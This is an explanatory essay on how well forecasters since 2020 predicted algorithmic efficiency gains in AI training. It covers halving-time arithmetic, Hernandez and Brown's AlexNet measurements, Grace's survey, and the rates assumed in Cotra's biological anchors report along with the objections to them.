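# How well forecasters have predicted algorithmic efficiency gains in AI

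## What a forecast of algorithmic progress says and how it can be scored

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train an AI model. Developers keep reducing the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance by improving model designs, training procedures and data. This reduction is usually called algorithmic progress.

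The rate of algorithmic progress matters for predicting AI because the savings in compute multiply with growth in chips and spending. A developer who has twice the hardware and needs half the compute for each task can do four times as much. Outsiders can track hardware and spending fairly well, but they have to infer algorithmic progress from scattered published results. Many people have nonetheless estimated the rate since 2020: writers of reports on when transformative AI (AI with an economic effect comparable to the industrial revolution's) might arrive, entrants in forecasting tournaments, researchers answering surveys, and heads of AI companies.

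The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because most of the literature uses it to cover better training data as well as better algorithms. It does not cover cheaper chips. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tried, six years of better data cut the compute needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The research group Epoch AI also lists data quality alongside algorithms on *AI software progress*, its page tracking the trend.

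### A model retrained more cheaply

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model, about the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model from 2019, until it predicts unseen text to a set accuracy. Everyone uses the same kind of eight-chip machine, and the fastest run holds the record. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

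A 31-fold reduction in 22 months means the requirement halved about once every 4.4 months, a gain of roughly 6.5x a year. This is not a reliable estimate of the industry's rate, because the record is measured in minutes rather than FLOP and so also counts tricks that keep the chips busier. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which analyzes the same contest, also warns that the contest misses effects that depend on scale and suffers from benchmark hacking.

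Training cost can be a more misleading measure of algorithmic progress than training time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, describes nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 spent on GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay roughly attributes 6x of that drop to cheaper hardware and 2.5x to engineering that fits the software to particular chips, which leaves about 40x for better learning methods and data. The yearly gain is therefore 2.5x measured in dollars but about 1.7x measured in FLOP.

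### Halving times, annual factors and effective compute

The halving time, h, is the number of months in which the compute for a fixed performance falls by half. The annual factor is how many times less compute the same performance needs after one year, so at 3x a year a third of the compute is enough. A year holds 12/h halvings, and therefore:

annual factor = 2^(12/h)

Some sources give rates in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, per year:

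OOM per year = 12 × log10(2) / h ≈ 3.61/h

| Halving time (months) | Annual factor | OOM per year | Compute still needed after one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2.8x | 0.45 | 35% |
| 16 | 1.7x | 0.23 | 59% |
| 24 | 1.4x | 0.15 | 71% |
| 42 | 1.2x | 0.09 | 82% |

The rows differ fairly little over one year but widely over six. With a halving time of 30 months, the compute requirement halves 2.4 times in six years, falling about 5x. With 16 months it falls about 23x, and with 8 months it halves nine times, falling 512x. A forecaster who assumed 30 months when the true halving time was 8 would, after six years, be wrong by a factor of nearly 100 about what a given amount of compute can achieve.

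Halving times are also awkward to average. If one forecaster says 8 months and another says 24, the average is 16 months, which implies an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. But 8 months means 1.5 halvings a year and 24 months means 0.5, and the average of those is one halving a year, or 2x. Yearly rates can be added, unlike halving times, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the amount of training data, so they estimate how fast the requirement for each is falling and add the two rates. If each requirement halved every 16 months, the compute requirement would halve every 8 months.

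Effective compute puts hardware and algorithms on one scale by multiplying physical training compute by the efficiency gain since some base year. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the base year's has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what the old methods would have needed for the same result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked readers to imagine scaling up older models to current capabilities with only more parameters, more data and some tuning.

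### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's performance. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain at the scale of the largest current models.

Catch-up progress is easier to observe than frontier progress. Scher (2025) points out in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* that measuring it takes a release date, a benchmark score and an estimate of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the best new model. Almost nobody will pay to test this directly, so researchers usually train a family of smaller models with the old methods, plot performance against compute, and extend the curve. The two rates need not agree. Catch-up may well be faster, since latecomers can train small models on the output of large ones and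 already know that the target is reachable.

Even at the frontier, the size of the efficiency gain depends on the scale of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model, using new methods, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain is about 3x. Now suppose the company uses the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, so the gain is 2.5x. The difference comes from scale-dependent improvements, which save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones.

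### Four kinds of forecast

An explicit prediction gives a rate or a quantity, a period and ideally an interval. Scher expected catch-up progress of about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. A commenter on the post then made a prediction that anyone could check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on September 29, 2025, had scored 65.9 on a composite index of benchmarks with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The commenter predicted that by September 29, 2026, the lowest training compute used to reach a score of 65 would be around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. This would be a 12.7x reduction in compute, with an interval from about 4x to 63x.

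One can score such a forecast by comparing its central figure with the outcome and checking whether the outcome falls within the interval. A single hit is weak evidence that the forecaster is well calibrated, especially when the interval spans a factor of a hundred. A forecaster could also predict the target correctly and still be wrong about the underlying rate of progress. The commenter expected this target to overstate real catch-up progress, having argued earlier that developers of later models are more likely to tune them to benchmarks.

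In a timeline model, the rate of algorithmic progress is an assumption. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* has four components that a user can adjust: investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress, and the compute that transformative AI would require. Investment and hardware prices determine the physical FLOP available in a given year, the assumed rate of algorithmic progress converts that into effective FLOP, and the result is a probability of transformative AI for each year. Later measurements can test the assumed rate, but they cannot test the output date in the same way, and an accurate date could result from two wrong inputs whose errors cancel. If the modeler deliberately set the rate below the measured trend, on the grounds that narrow benchmarks improve faster than the broad task being modeled, a benchmark trend tests the assumption only in part.

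A question on a forecasting platform, a website where many people enter probabilities for the same event, comes with resolution rules that name a benchmark or other quantity, a date, and a source that settles the outcome. The platform can then apply a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they actually believe (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023, *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*). This makes the scoring rigorous, but only for the question as written. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown's approach is sensitive to the exact benchmark and threshold. A platform question that relies on a similar measurement has the same problem, and good forecasters may lose points because the threshold was oddly chosen.

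Surveys often ask researchers how much of recent progress came from algorithms and how much from more computing power. The answers don't commit respondents to any future rate of progress, and no future event can settle them. They can be tested against a statistical breakdown of the same period, but that breakdown depends on its own method. Because the factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by orders of magnitude. If compute grew 100x and efficiency 10x, effective compute grew by three orders of magnitude, and algorithms supplied one of them, or a third of the growth. A respondent who thinks in plain multiples may say a tenth.

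### Scoring on the logarithm of growth

Suppose a forecast was 1.3x a year and the measured rate turned out to be 3x. The forecast is 43% of the measured figure. After six years, however, the totals are about 4.8x and 729x, and the same forecast is less than 1% of the measured figure. The logarithms behave better. The logarithm of 1.3 is 0.24 times the logarithm of 3, and the six-year totals give 0.24 as well. The forecaster expected about a quarter of the growth that occurred, whatever the period. As a rule:

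share of growth expected = log(forecast annual factor) / log(measured annual factor) = measured halving time / forecast halving time

A value of 1 is exact. Below 1 the forecast was too slow, and above 1 it was too fast.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with case counts, which also grow exponentially early in an outbreak. Bosse and colleagues show that the error in the logarithm of a forecast equals the error in the average growth rate times the length of the period, so scoring on the log scale measures how well someone forecast the growth rate. Raw errors are larger for overprediction than for equally mistaken underprediction. If the true rate is 3x a year, the total gain over two years is 9x. Someone who forecast 1.5x a year expected 2.25x and missed by 6.75, while someone who forecast 6x a year expected 36x and missed by 27. The second error is four times as large, although both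 forecasters had the annual rate wrong by a factor of two. Scoring by raw errors would therefore make a group who all forecast too little growth look better than an equally mistaken group who all forecast too much.

### The error range of the measured rate

The measured rate in the formula is an estimate, and some of the choices behind it are arbitrary. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They add that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x. Over seven years, this lowers the rate only from about 1.7x to 1.6x a year. Smoothing the schedule by which newer models lowered their learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) had a larger effect, often raising the measured efficiency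 by a factor of 2 to 4.

Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to published results for language models from 2012 to 2023. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or efficiency gains of about 1.8x to 6.3x a year. When they pooled the ten versions that predicted held-out data best, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months corresponds to a gain of 256x a year. Anson Ho surveyed the estimates available by early 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and found error ranges that ran from about 1.1x to 300x a year, and researchers still disagreed about which rate was right.

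This uncertainty affects the score. A forecaster who assumed a halving time of 16 months expected about half of the growth implied by the preferred estimate, and 28% or 89% of the growth implied by the ends of its interval. All three shares are below 100%, so the forecaster seems to have underestimated growth, but by how much is very uncertain. The pooled interval reaches 17.6 months, so under that interval even the underestimate is not certain.

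## The evidence forecasters had by 2020

In mid-2020, forecasters had little evidence about the rate of algorithmic progress: a 2013 survey of older computing problems, a May 2020 OpenAI paper on image classifiers, and tests of commercial optimization software that both works cite.

### Grace's survey of six domains

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered records of progress in Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true), game playing, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace found that, overall, algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware to this progress. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, and the percentages refer to orders of magnitude, the computation needed for a given result would have halved every two to four years. Grace did not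 make that conversion, and the data are too mixed to support it.

Progress in chess is hard to convert into a halving time for the computing power needed to play at a given level. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. Grace attributed roughly half of that gain to hardware, which leaves about 25 points a year for software. The halving time depends on how many points a doubling of computer speed adds. An older rule of thumb in Grace's survey implies about 77, which gives a halving time of about 37 months. A 2008 hardware change on one rating list suggests 30 at most, which gives 14 months or less. The conversion is harder still for Go, because each further doubling of hardware added fewer points than the one before.

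Progress in satisfiability solvers is easier to convert into a halving time, because organizers of a regular competition time the solvers on known problems. Across 189 problem comparisons between consecutive contests, the average solving time fell by 35% over two years, a halving time of about 39 months. But the halving time was nearly five years between 2007 and 2009, and 19 months between 2009 and 2011. Solving times also fell faster on harder problems than on easy ones. Ho and colleagues describe a different test from 2020, in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems.

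In factoring, the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used for the records rose roughly 10,000-fold after 1990, and Grace could not separate how much of the growth came from better algorithms. For machine learning, the domain that matters most here, the survey has accuracy scores but almost no data on compute. For example, the accuracy of programs that parse sentences rose from 60–77% in 1989 to about 93% in 2008, but those scores alone can't be used to calculate a halving time for the compute required.

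Grace advised readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic, because people tend to write about problems where progress has been fast, and easily measured qualities may improve faster than the ones we care about. The physics figures, for instance, came from a report that argued for more support for large simulations. Most of the figures measure how well a finished program runs, not the compute needed to train one. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, noted on its summary page that the figures were out of date for machine learning by 2017.

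### Counting the compute to match AlexNet

Grace's survey includes a 2013 email in which the computer scientist Yann LeCun described the shock in October 2012 when Geoffrey Hinton's team won the ImageNet image recognition contest with 15% error, against 25% for everyone else. Hernandez and Brown used the winning model, AlexNet, as their fixed point of comparison in 2020.

Their target was AlexNet's "top-5" accuracy of 79.1%, meaning that the correct label was among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They took existing open-source versions of AlexNet and its successors, including VGG, GoogLeNet, several ResNets, DenseNet, MobileNet and ShuffleNet, and trained them mostly with the suggested settings. For each model they noted how many passes through the training images it needed to match AlexNet. Then they multiplied:

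training compute = FLOP per image × images per pass × number of passes

Hernandez and Brown list 0.77 billion operations per image and 90 passes through the training images for AlexNet, against 0.39 billion and 4 passes for EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 model. Each pass covers 1.28 million images for every model, so that number cancels out of the comparison. The ratio of training operations is (0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4), or about 44.

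The last point, on which the 44x depends, relies on a number of passes supplied by EfficientNet's developers, not on the researchers' own training runs. The count is also coarse. Five passes instead of four would have reduced the gain to about 36x, but would have lengthened the halving time by only about a month.

Sixteen models appear in the comparison, but only six of them define the trend, because the others never held the record for least compute. VGG-11 and a wide ResNet actually needed more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The record fell in uneven steps and for different reasons:

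| Record holder | Reduction from fewer passes | Reduction from cheaper passes | Total gain over AlexNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8x | 5.5x | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

A 44-fold fall over seven years is about 5.5 halvings, or one every 15 months and a little more; Hernandez and Brown report 16 months. They compare this with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law over the same period, assuming the traditional doubling every two years, though according to a footnote in OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, the actual trend in computing per dollar had recently slowed.

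All of this is catch-up progress, as defined earlier, toward an easy target. By 2019 good classifiers exceeded AlexNet's accuracy within their first few passes through the training data. Some of the gain came from using models sized for that target. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet-50, it reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute. They worried that the rate would depend on the target, so they made a rougher check at the level of ResNet-50, which has a top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. They found a 10-fold fall in compute over four years and reported a halving time of 17 months, close to the 16 months for AlexNet's level. (A 10-fold fall in exactly four years would mean a halving time of 14 months, so either the factor or the period must be heavily rounded.) The check is some evidence that the rate depends little on the target within image classification, though both targets use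 the same dataset and end with the same family of models.

### Faster rates in translation, Go and Dota

The same paper includes much faster rates, which people have quoted far less often than the 44x figure. The halving times below are calculated from the factors and periods that Hernandez and Brown give.

| Task | Earlier and later system | Fall in compute | Period | Implied halving time | Annual factor |
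| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq (2014), Transformer (2017) | 61x | 3 years | 6 months | 3.9x |
| English–French translation | GNMT (2016), Transformer (2017) | 9x | 1 year | 4 months | 9x |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (2017), AlphaZero (2018) | 8x | 1 year | 4 months | 8x |
| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five, OpenAI Five Rerun (both 2019) | 5x | 2 months | 26 days | not meaningful |

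The Transformer, the design on which later language models build, used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train in its base version and matched the older Seq2Seq system at translation about 20% of the way through. Hernandez and Brown put Seq2Seq's training at 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which gives a gain of 4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸), or about 61x. The Seq2Seq number comes from OpenAI's earlier study of training compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* describes one method used in that study, which was to multiply the chips' peak speed by the training time and by a guess at their utilization, typically 33% for graphics processors. If the Seq2Seq estimate was twice the true value, the gain would still be about 30x, and the halving time a little over seven months.

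The game results deserve less weight. Hernandez and Brown place them in a "different regime" because each reflects one research group improving its own system over a short time. In Dota, the game's publisher kept changing the rules during the original ten-month training run, so some of the saving came from training on the final version from the start. The period is given as two months in the paper and three in OpenAI's blog post. On the other hand, progress in Go could have slowed drastically and still outpaced vision. Another 3x over the next five years would have brought the total to 24x in six years, slightly more than vision's 16-month halving time yields.

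By May 2020, forecasters had a published halving time of six months for translation, a language task, as well as the 16 months for vision. Over three years, a six-month halving time compounds to a 64x gain, compared with under 5x for 16 months. Hernandez and Brown named language and games as the areas attracting the most attention and investment, which is a reason to think the translation figure was more relevant for forecasting. But that figure is based on only two endpoints, and the later one is among the most important inventions in the field. A rate measured across a breakthrough will usually be too high for the years without one. Ho and colleagues later estimated a halving time of 8.4 months for language models, much closer to the figure for translation than to the one for vision.

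### The linear programming trend

Hernandez and Brown compared their result with a longer series from optimization software, in which speed on fixed hardware had doubled every 13 months for 21 years. Over that time, the software improvements gave a speedup of about 500,000x, compared with about 1,500x from Moore's law. They discuss the series under the heading of linear programming, which finds the best plan under linear constraints, such as the cheapest way to run a refinery. But the data are for mixed-integer programming, a harder problem in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers.

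*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes a 2007 test in which Bixby ran twelve successive versions of the solver CPLEX on 1,892 real-world problems, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds per attempt. Multiplying the average speedups from each version to the next gave a total of more than 29,000x. Releases of a newer solver, Gurobi, brought a further 16.2x speedup by 2012, for a combined speedup of about 470,000x, or nearly 19 doublings.

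Progress was less smooth than "every 13 months" suggests. A single release in 1998 brought a speedup of more than 10x because its developers implemented some thirty years of published theory that commercial products had ignored. Progress in linear programming itself was even less regular. One solver became 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, doubling in speed about every 16 months, but after that Bixby saw essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms, so a forecast that extended the trend from 2004 would soon have been badly wrong.

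The measured rate also depends on how the gains are added up. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, cite a direct comparison of CPLEX's 1991 and 2007 versions, the first and last in Bixby's test. The average speedup was 67.9x, or a doubling every 32 months. This is probably too low, since the old version could solve only 15% of a similar set of problems within the time limit, and nobody knows how long it would have needed for the rest. Still, the gap between 67.9x and 29,000x for the same two versions is a reason to be wary of quoting either as the rate. For 2001 to 2020, Koch and colleagues found gains of about 50x for mixed-integer problems, a doubling roughly every three and a half years, and about 9x for linear ones, a doubling roughly every six years. They consider these figures underestimates for the same reason.

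Forecasters in 2020 did not have that later study, but Hernandez and Brown had given them two reasons to be cautious. Bixby ran Gurobi, so he had an incentive to show large gains, and the progress he reported was the fastest long-run progress Hernandez and Brown knew of in any comparable field.

### What Hernandez and Brown said about the future

Hernandez and Brown did not forecast whether the efficiency trend they had observed would continue. They wrote that the question was outside the scope of their paper because a credible answer would be a substantial project in itself. They did discuss what would follow if the trend continued. They thought their results justified a modest shift toward expecting faster progress in the short term, and potentially a large one for the long term. They also pointed out that Gordon Moore had proposed his law after only six doublings, about as many as they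 had observed. They added that if efficiency began to improve by only about 2x every five years, that would be a clear sign of a slowdown.

Hernandez and Brown's first stated limitation was that they had few data points, from only a few tasks. All of those tasks had received heavy investment and seen large, widely acknowledged progress, so the rates might not hold for others, such as some kinds of reasoning. Private investment in AI startups had also grown from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they thought this growth was probably important to keeping up the pace. If so, forecasting algorithmic progress also requires forecasting spending.

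They nevertheless believed that 44x was more likely to understate progress in the field than to overstate it. The measure starts with the first model to reach the target, so it leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods. They guessed that scaling up DQN, a 2013 system for playing Atari games, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They suggested estimating such savings from scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate performance to compute.

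In a section they called more speculative than the rest, Hernandez and Brown combined the 25x gain in algorithmic efficiency up to 2018 with OpenAI's estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. This gave an estimated 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms accounted for about a fifth of that growth.

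OpenAI planned to continue the series and invited outside researchers to submit new efficiency records for image classification and translation. A January 2025 snapshot of the project's page, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), lists its last update as June 1, 2020, less than two months after the page went up. The 2019 figures therefore remained the standard reference. The biological anchors report, a 2020 forecast of when transformative AI might arrive, used them, and a forecasting tournament based a question on the 44x figure.

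## The slower halving times assumed in the 2020 biological anchors report

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) estimated when a developer could afford the compute to train a transformative model. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, worked on the report mainly from May 2019 to July 2020, so the draft was nearly done when Hernandez and Brown's paper came out. She first estimated a probability distribution over the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 methods. She then forecast how much compute developers could buy for the largest training run in each later year, given chip prices and willingness to spend. Algorithmic progress lowers the 2020 requirement each year, so faster progress means developers can afford the training run sooner. The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100,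 according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

### Where the halving time entered the calculation

Nobody could measure the 2020 requirement, so Cotra took six guesses from biology, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarizes. The evolution anchor equates the requirement with all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. The lifetime anchor equates it with what one human brain performs up to the age of 32. The genome anchor supposes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The remaining three start from the brain's processing power and the way that neural networks need more data as they grow. For these, Cotra used the formula

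training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", a second of its own experience, and Cotra centered it on 10¹⁶. P is the number of parameters, centered on 3 × 10¹⁴, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. With about 22 trillion data points and a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to the short-horizon anchor's median of 10³¹ FLOP. Cotra thought horizons of several subjective years were also plausible, and the long-horizon anchor's median is 10³⁸ FLOP.

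The halving time, h, then lowers each of these figures:

requirement in year t = requirement in 2020 / 2^((t − 2020)/h)

Cotra set the halving time h separately for each anchor and also capped how far the requirement could fall by 2100. The annual factors below are calculated from the halving times. The probabilities add up to 90% because Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough.

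| Anchor | Probability | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Halving time | Annual factor | Largest total reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 1.2x | 100x |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 1.3x | 100x |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1.3x | 1,000x |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1.4x | 1,000x |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 1.4x | 10,000x |
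| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 1.4x | 100,000x |

The yearly rates, weighted by these probabilities, average about 1.35x, which is a halving time of roughly 28 months. That compounds to a 6x gain over six years, compared with 23x at the 16-month halving time measured for image classifiers. The short-horizon anchor, which most resembles the training of a language model, has one of the slowest rates and the least room to improve.

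The ceilings on total efficiency gains hardly matter at the rates Cotra assumed. At a constant pace, the short-horizon requirement would take about 20 years to fall by its full 100x. With the halving time of about 8 months that Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models, it would have reached that limit in less than four and a half years, before the end of 2024. Correcting the model's halving time without changing the ceilings therefore captures only part of the effect. The ceilings also look low compared with earlier progress, since Ho and colleagues' rate compounds to more than 50,000x between 2012 and 2023. But large past gains could equally mean that fewer remain, and there is still no good way to estimate how much more efficiency can improve.

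Cotra distinguished this steady improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible. The accompanying spreadsheet accounts for breakthroughs in a separate setting, the probability that a transformative model needs more compute than every anchor allows. This probability can fall between the start of the period and 2100. The spreadsheet does not account for a breakthrough that causes a sudden thousandfold cut in one anchor's compute requirement.

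### Cotra's reasons for going slower than 16 months

Cotra started from two halving times published by Hernandez and Brown, 16 months for image classifiers and 13 months for optimization software. These were the slower rates in the paper, which also reported 6 months for translation.

Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, Grace's 2013 survey. She chose not to examine it closely because Grace had written most of it before the deep learning boom and its results were hard to convert into compute for a fixed task. Instead she relied on Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and knew the survey. Christiano thought that progress across Grace's six domains was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months, similar to Hernandez and Brown's figures or slightly slower. This reading is somewhat generous, since Grace's overall finding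 is closer to a halving time of two to four years. Cotra's final range of 2 to 3.5 years fits Grace's finding better than it fits Christiano's range, because it excludes the faster half of his range.

The report argues for slower rates in one paragraph, which Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes in full. The report's first reason is that the measured rates come from image classification and integer programming, which are narrow problems with simple benchmarks that large groups of researchers can optimize directly. The compute needed for such problems may therefore fall faster than the compute needed for a broad task.

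Language modeling, the first broader task that anyone measured carefully, improved faster than Cotra assumed. Ho and colleagues put the 90% confidence interval for its halving time at around 2 to 22 months, and even 22 months is shorter than any halving time in Cotra's table. Cotra's premise could still be right, because predicting the next word of a standard text collection is also a simple, well-defined benchmark. But the result suggests that efficiency had improved unusually slowly on the benchmark Cotra adjusted from. Astral Codex Ten attributes the gap to difficulty, arguing that matching AlexNet was an easy target where researchers had already found most of the savings, while improving the best models is a hard one where many remain.

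MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a related explanation. It attributes 91% of the efficiency gains, extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025, to innovations that depend on scale, and concludes that small models have gained several orders of magnitude less than people thought. If that is right, measurements on small image classifiers would miss most of the efficiency gains in training runs as large as Cotra's anchors require.

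Some later evidence favors Cotra. Catch-up progress has been much faster when measured by scores on public benchmarks than by text prediction. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the median trend is 16x a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Direct optimization of benchmarks could explain the gap, but so could newer models' use of more compute while answering, which a count of training FLOP leaves out. Nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

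Cotra also argued that nobody can optimize directly for transformative AI, because nobody has trained such a model. Researchers have to work on proxies, such as image classifiers or language models, and hope that the savings carry over. Savings found on small models have since carried over well to very large ones. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations used in pretraining two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Many would have been possible under a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

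Barnett's catalog includes only successes, though, so it would omit ideas that worked in small models but failed in large ones. The compute used to develop the more compute-intensive innovations also doubled every year, so small-scale proxies may not be enough indefinitely. The step that worried Cotra, from language models to a transformative model, cannot be tested while nobody knows how much compute a transformative model takes.

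The last reason was that transformative AI might require separate progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. If so, the problem with the slowest progress would limit how quickly the total training compute could fall. Suppose half of the compute goes to language and half to motor control, and only the language half improves, halving every 16 months. After six years, language needs very little compute, but the total is still 52% of what it was.

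But even in 2020, this was a weak reason to assume a halving time of two years or more. Hernandez and Brown's halving times for vision and translation were both under two years, so progress in both at once would still have been faster than Cotra assumed. Only motor control had not been measured, and remote work requires little of it. Cotra later wrote that the model envisioned in the report was one that could do almost everything a remote worker can do.

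Cotra did not derive the size of the adjustment from any of these reasons. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in whether and how much to slow the rates, and expected many readers to want different numbers and some to prefer faster rates. At the start of the section, Cotra warned, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Cotra had spent more time on each of the other three main inputs: the 2020 requirement, chip prices and spending.

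### The objections of 2021 and 2022

The blogger nostalgebraist quoted that warning against the report. His main complaint was that Cotra's elaborate model came down to assuming that Moore's law would continue. He added, almost as an aside, that the forecast for algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers, so readers should treat the results with even more caution. He praised Cotra for being open about how the time was spent, but thought Cotra had spent it on the wrong things. According to Astral Codex Ten, nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law, and his aside concerned the input that mattered most.

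Cotra had almost no other evidence to use, because the paper was the only attempt to measure training efficiency in deep learning. But the lack of evidence explains only part of the error. If Ho and colleagues' preferred figure of 8.4 months is correct, the paper's 16-month halving time implies efficiency growing at about 53% of the true rate, and Cotra's average of 28 months implies 30%. Relying on image classifiers made the forecast 1.9 times too slow, and Cotra's own adjustment slowed it by a further factor of 1.7.

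Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasting very short timelines, called the report the best thing anyone had written on the subject. He also worried that the compute requirement would fall faster than Cotra projected, and thought her estimate of the requirement in 2020 was too high. He recalls keeping the model's structure but changing each parameter in the spreadsheet to what seemed right to him, and getting a median of about 2030, two decades earlier than the report's. A critic replied that the model therefore seemed to be a way of making intuitions look rigorous, because the spreadsheet would produce whatever date its user already believed. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions.

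Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, made a more basic objection in December 2021, in an essay written as a fictional dialogue with Open Philanthropy. He argued that important advances in AI come from changes of paradigm, which no smooth halving time can represent. He proposed a test, which *Biological Anchors* quotes. If the model is right, AI had become about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, so the old techniques should be able to reproduce any deep learning result of 2021 with about 50 times as much compute. (Fifty-fold is between five and six halvings, or 11 to 17 years at a halving time of two to three years.) Yudkowsky plainly thought that nobody could do this. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy insists that its model fits the past very well, and Yudkowsky admits he cannot predict what explanation it would give.

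This is a good argument against treating efficiency as a single number. MIT FutureTech similarly concluded from measurements that when innovations depend on scale, progress can look exponential against one baseline algorithm and be zero against another. A fixed multiple of compute would therefore not make every old method match newer ones. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied to Yudkowsky that the report was a tool for informing views about timelines, not a complete source of them. That describes the report fairly but doesn't answer the question about paradigms.

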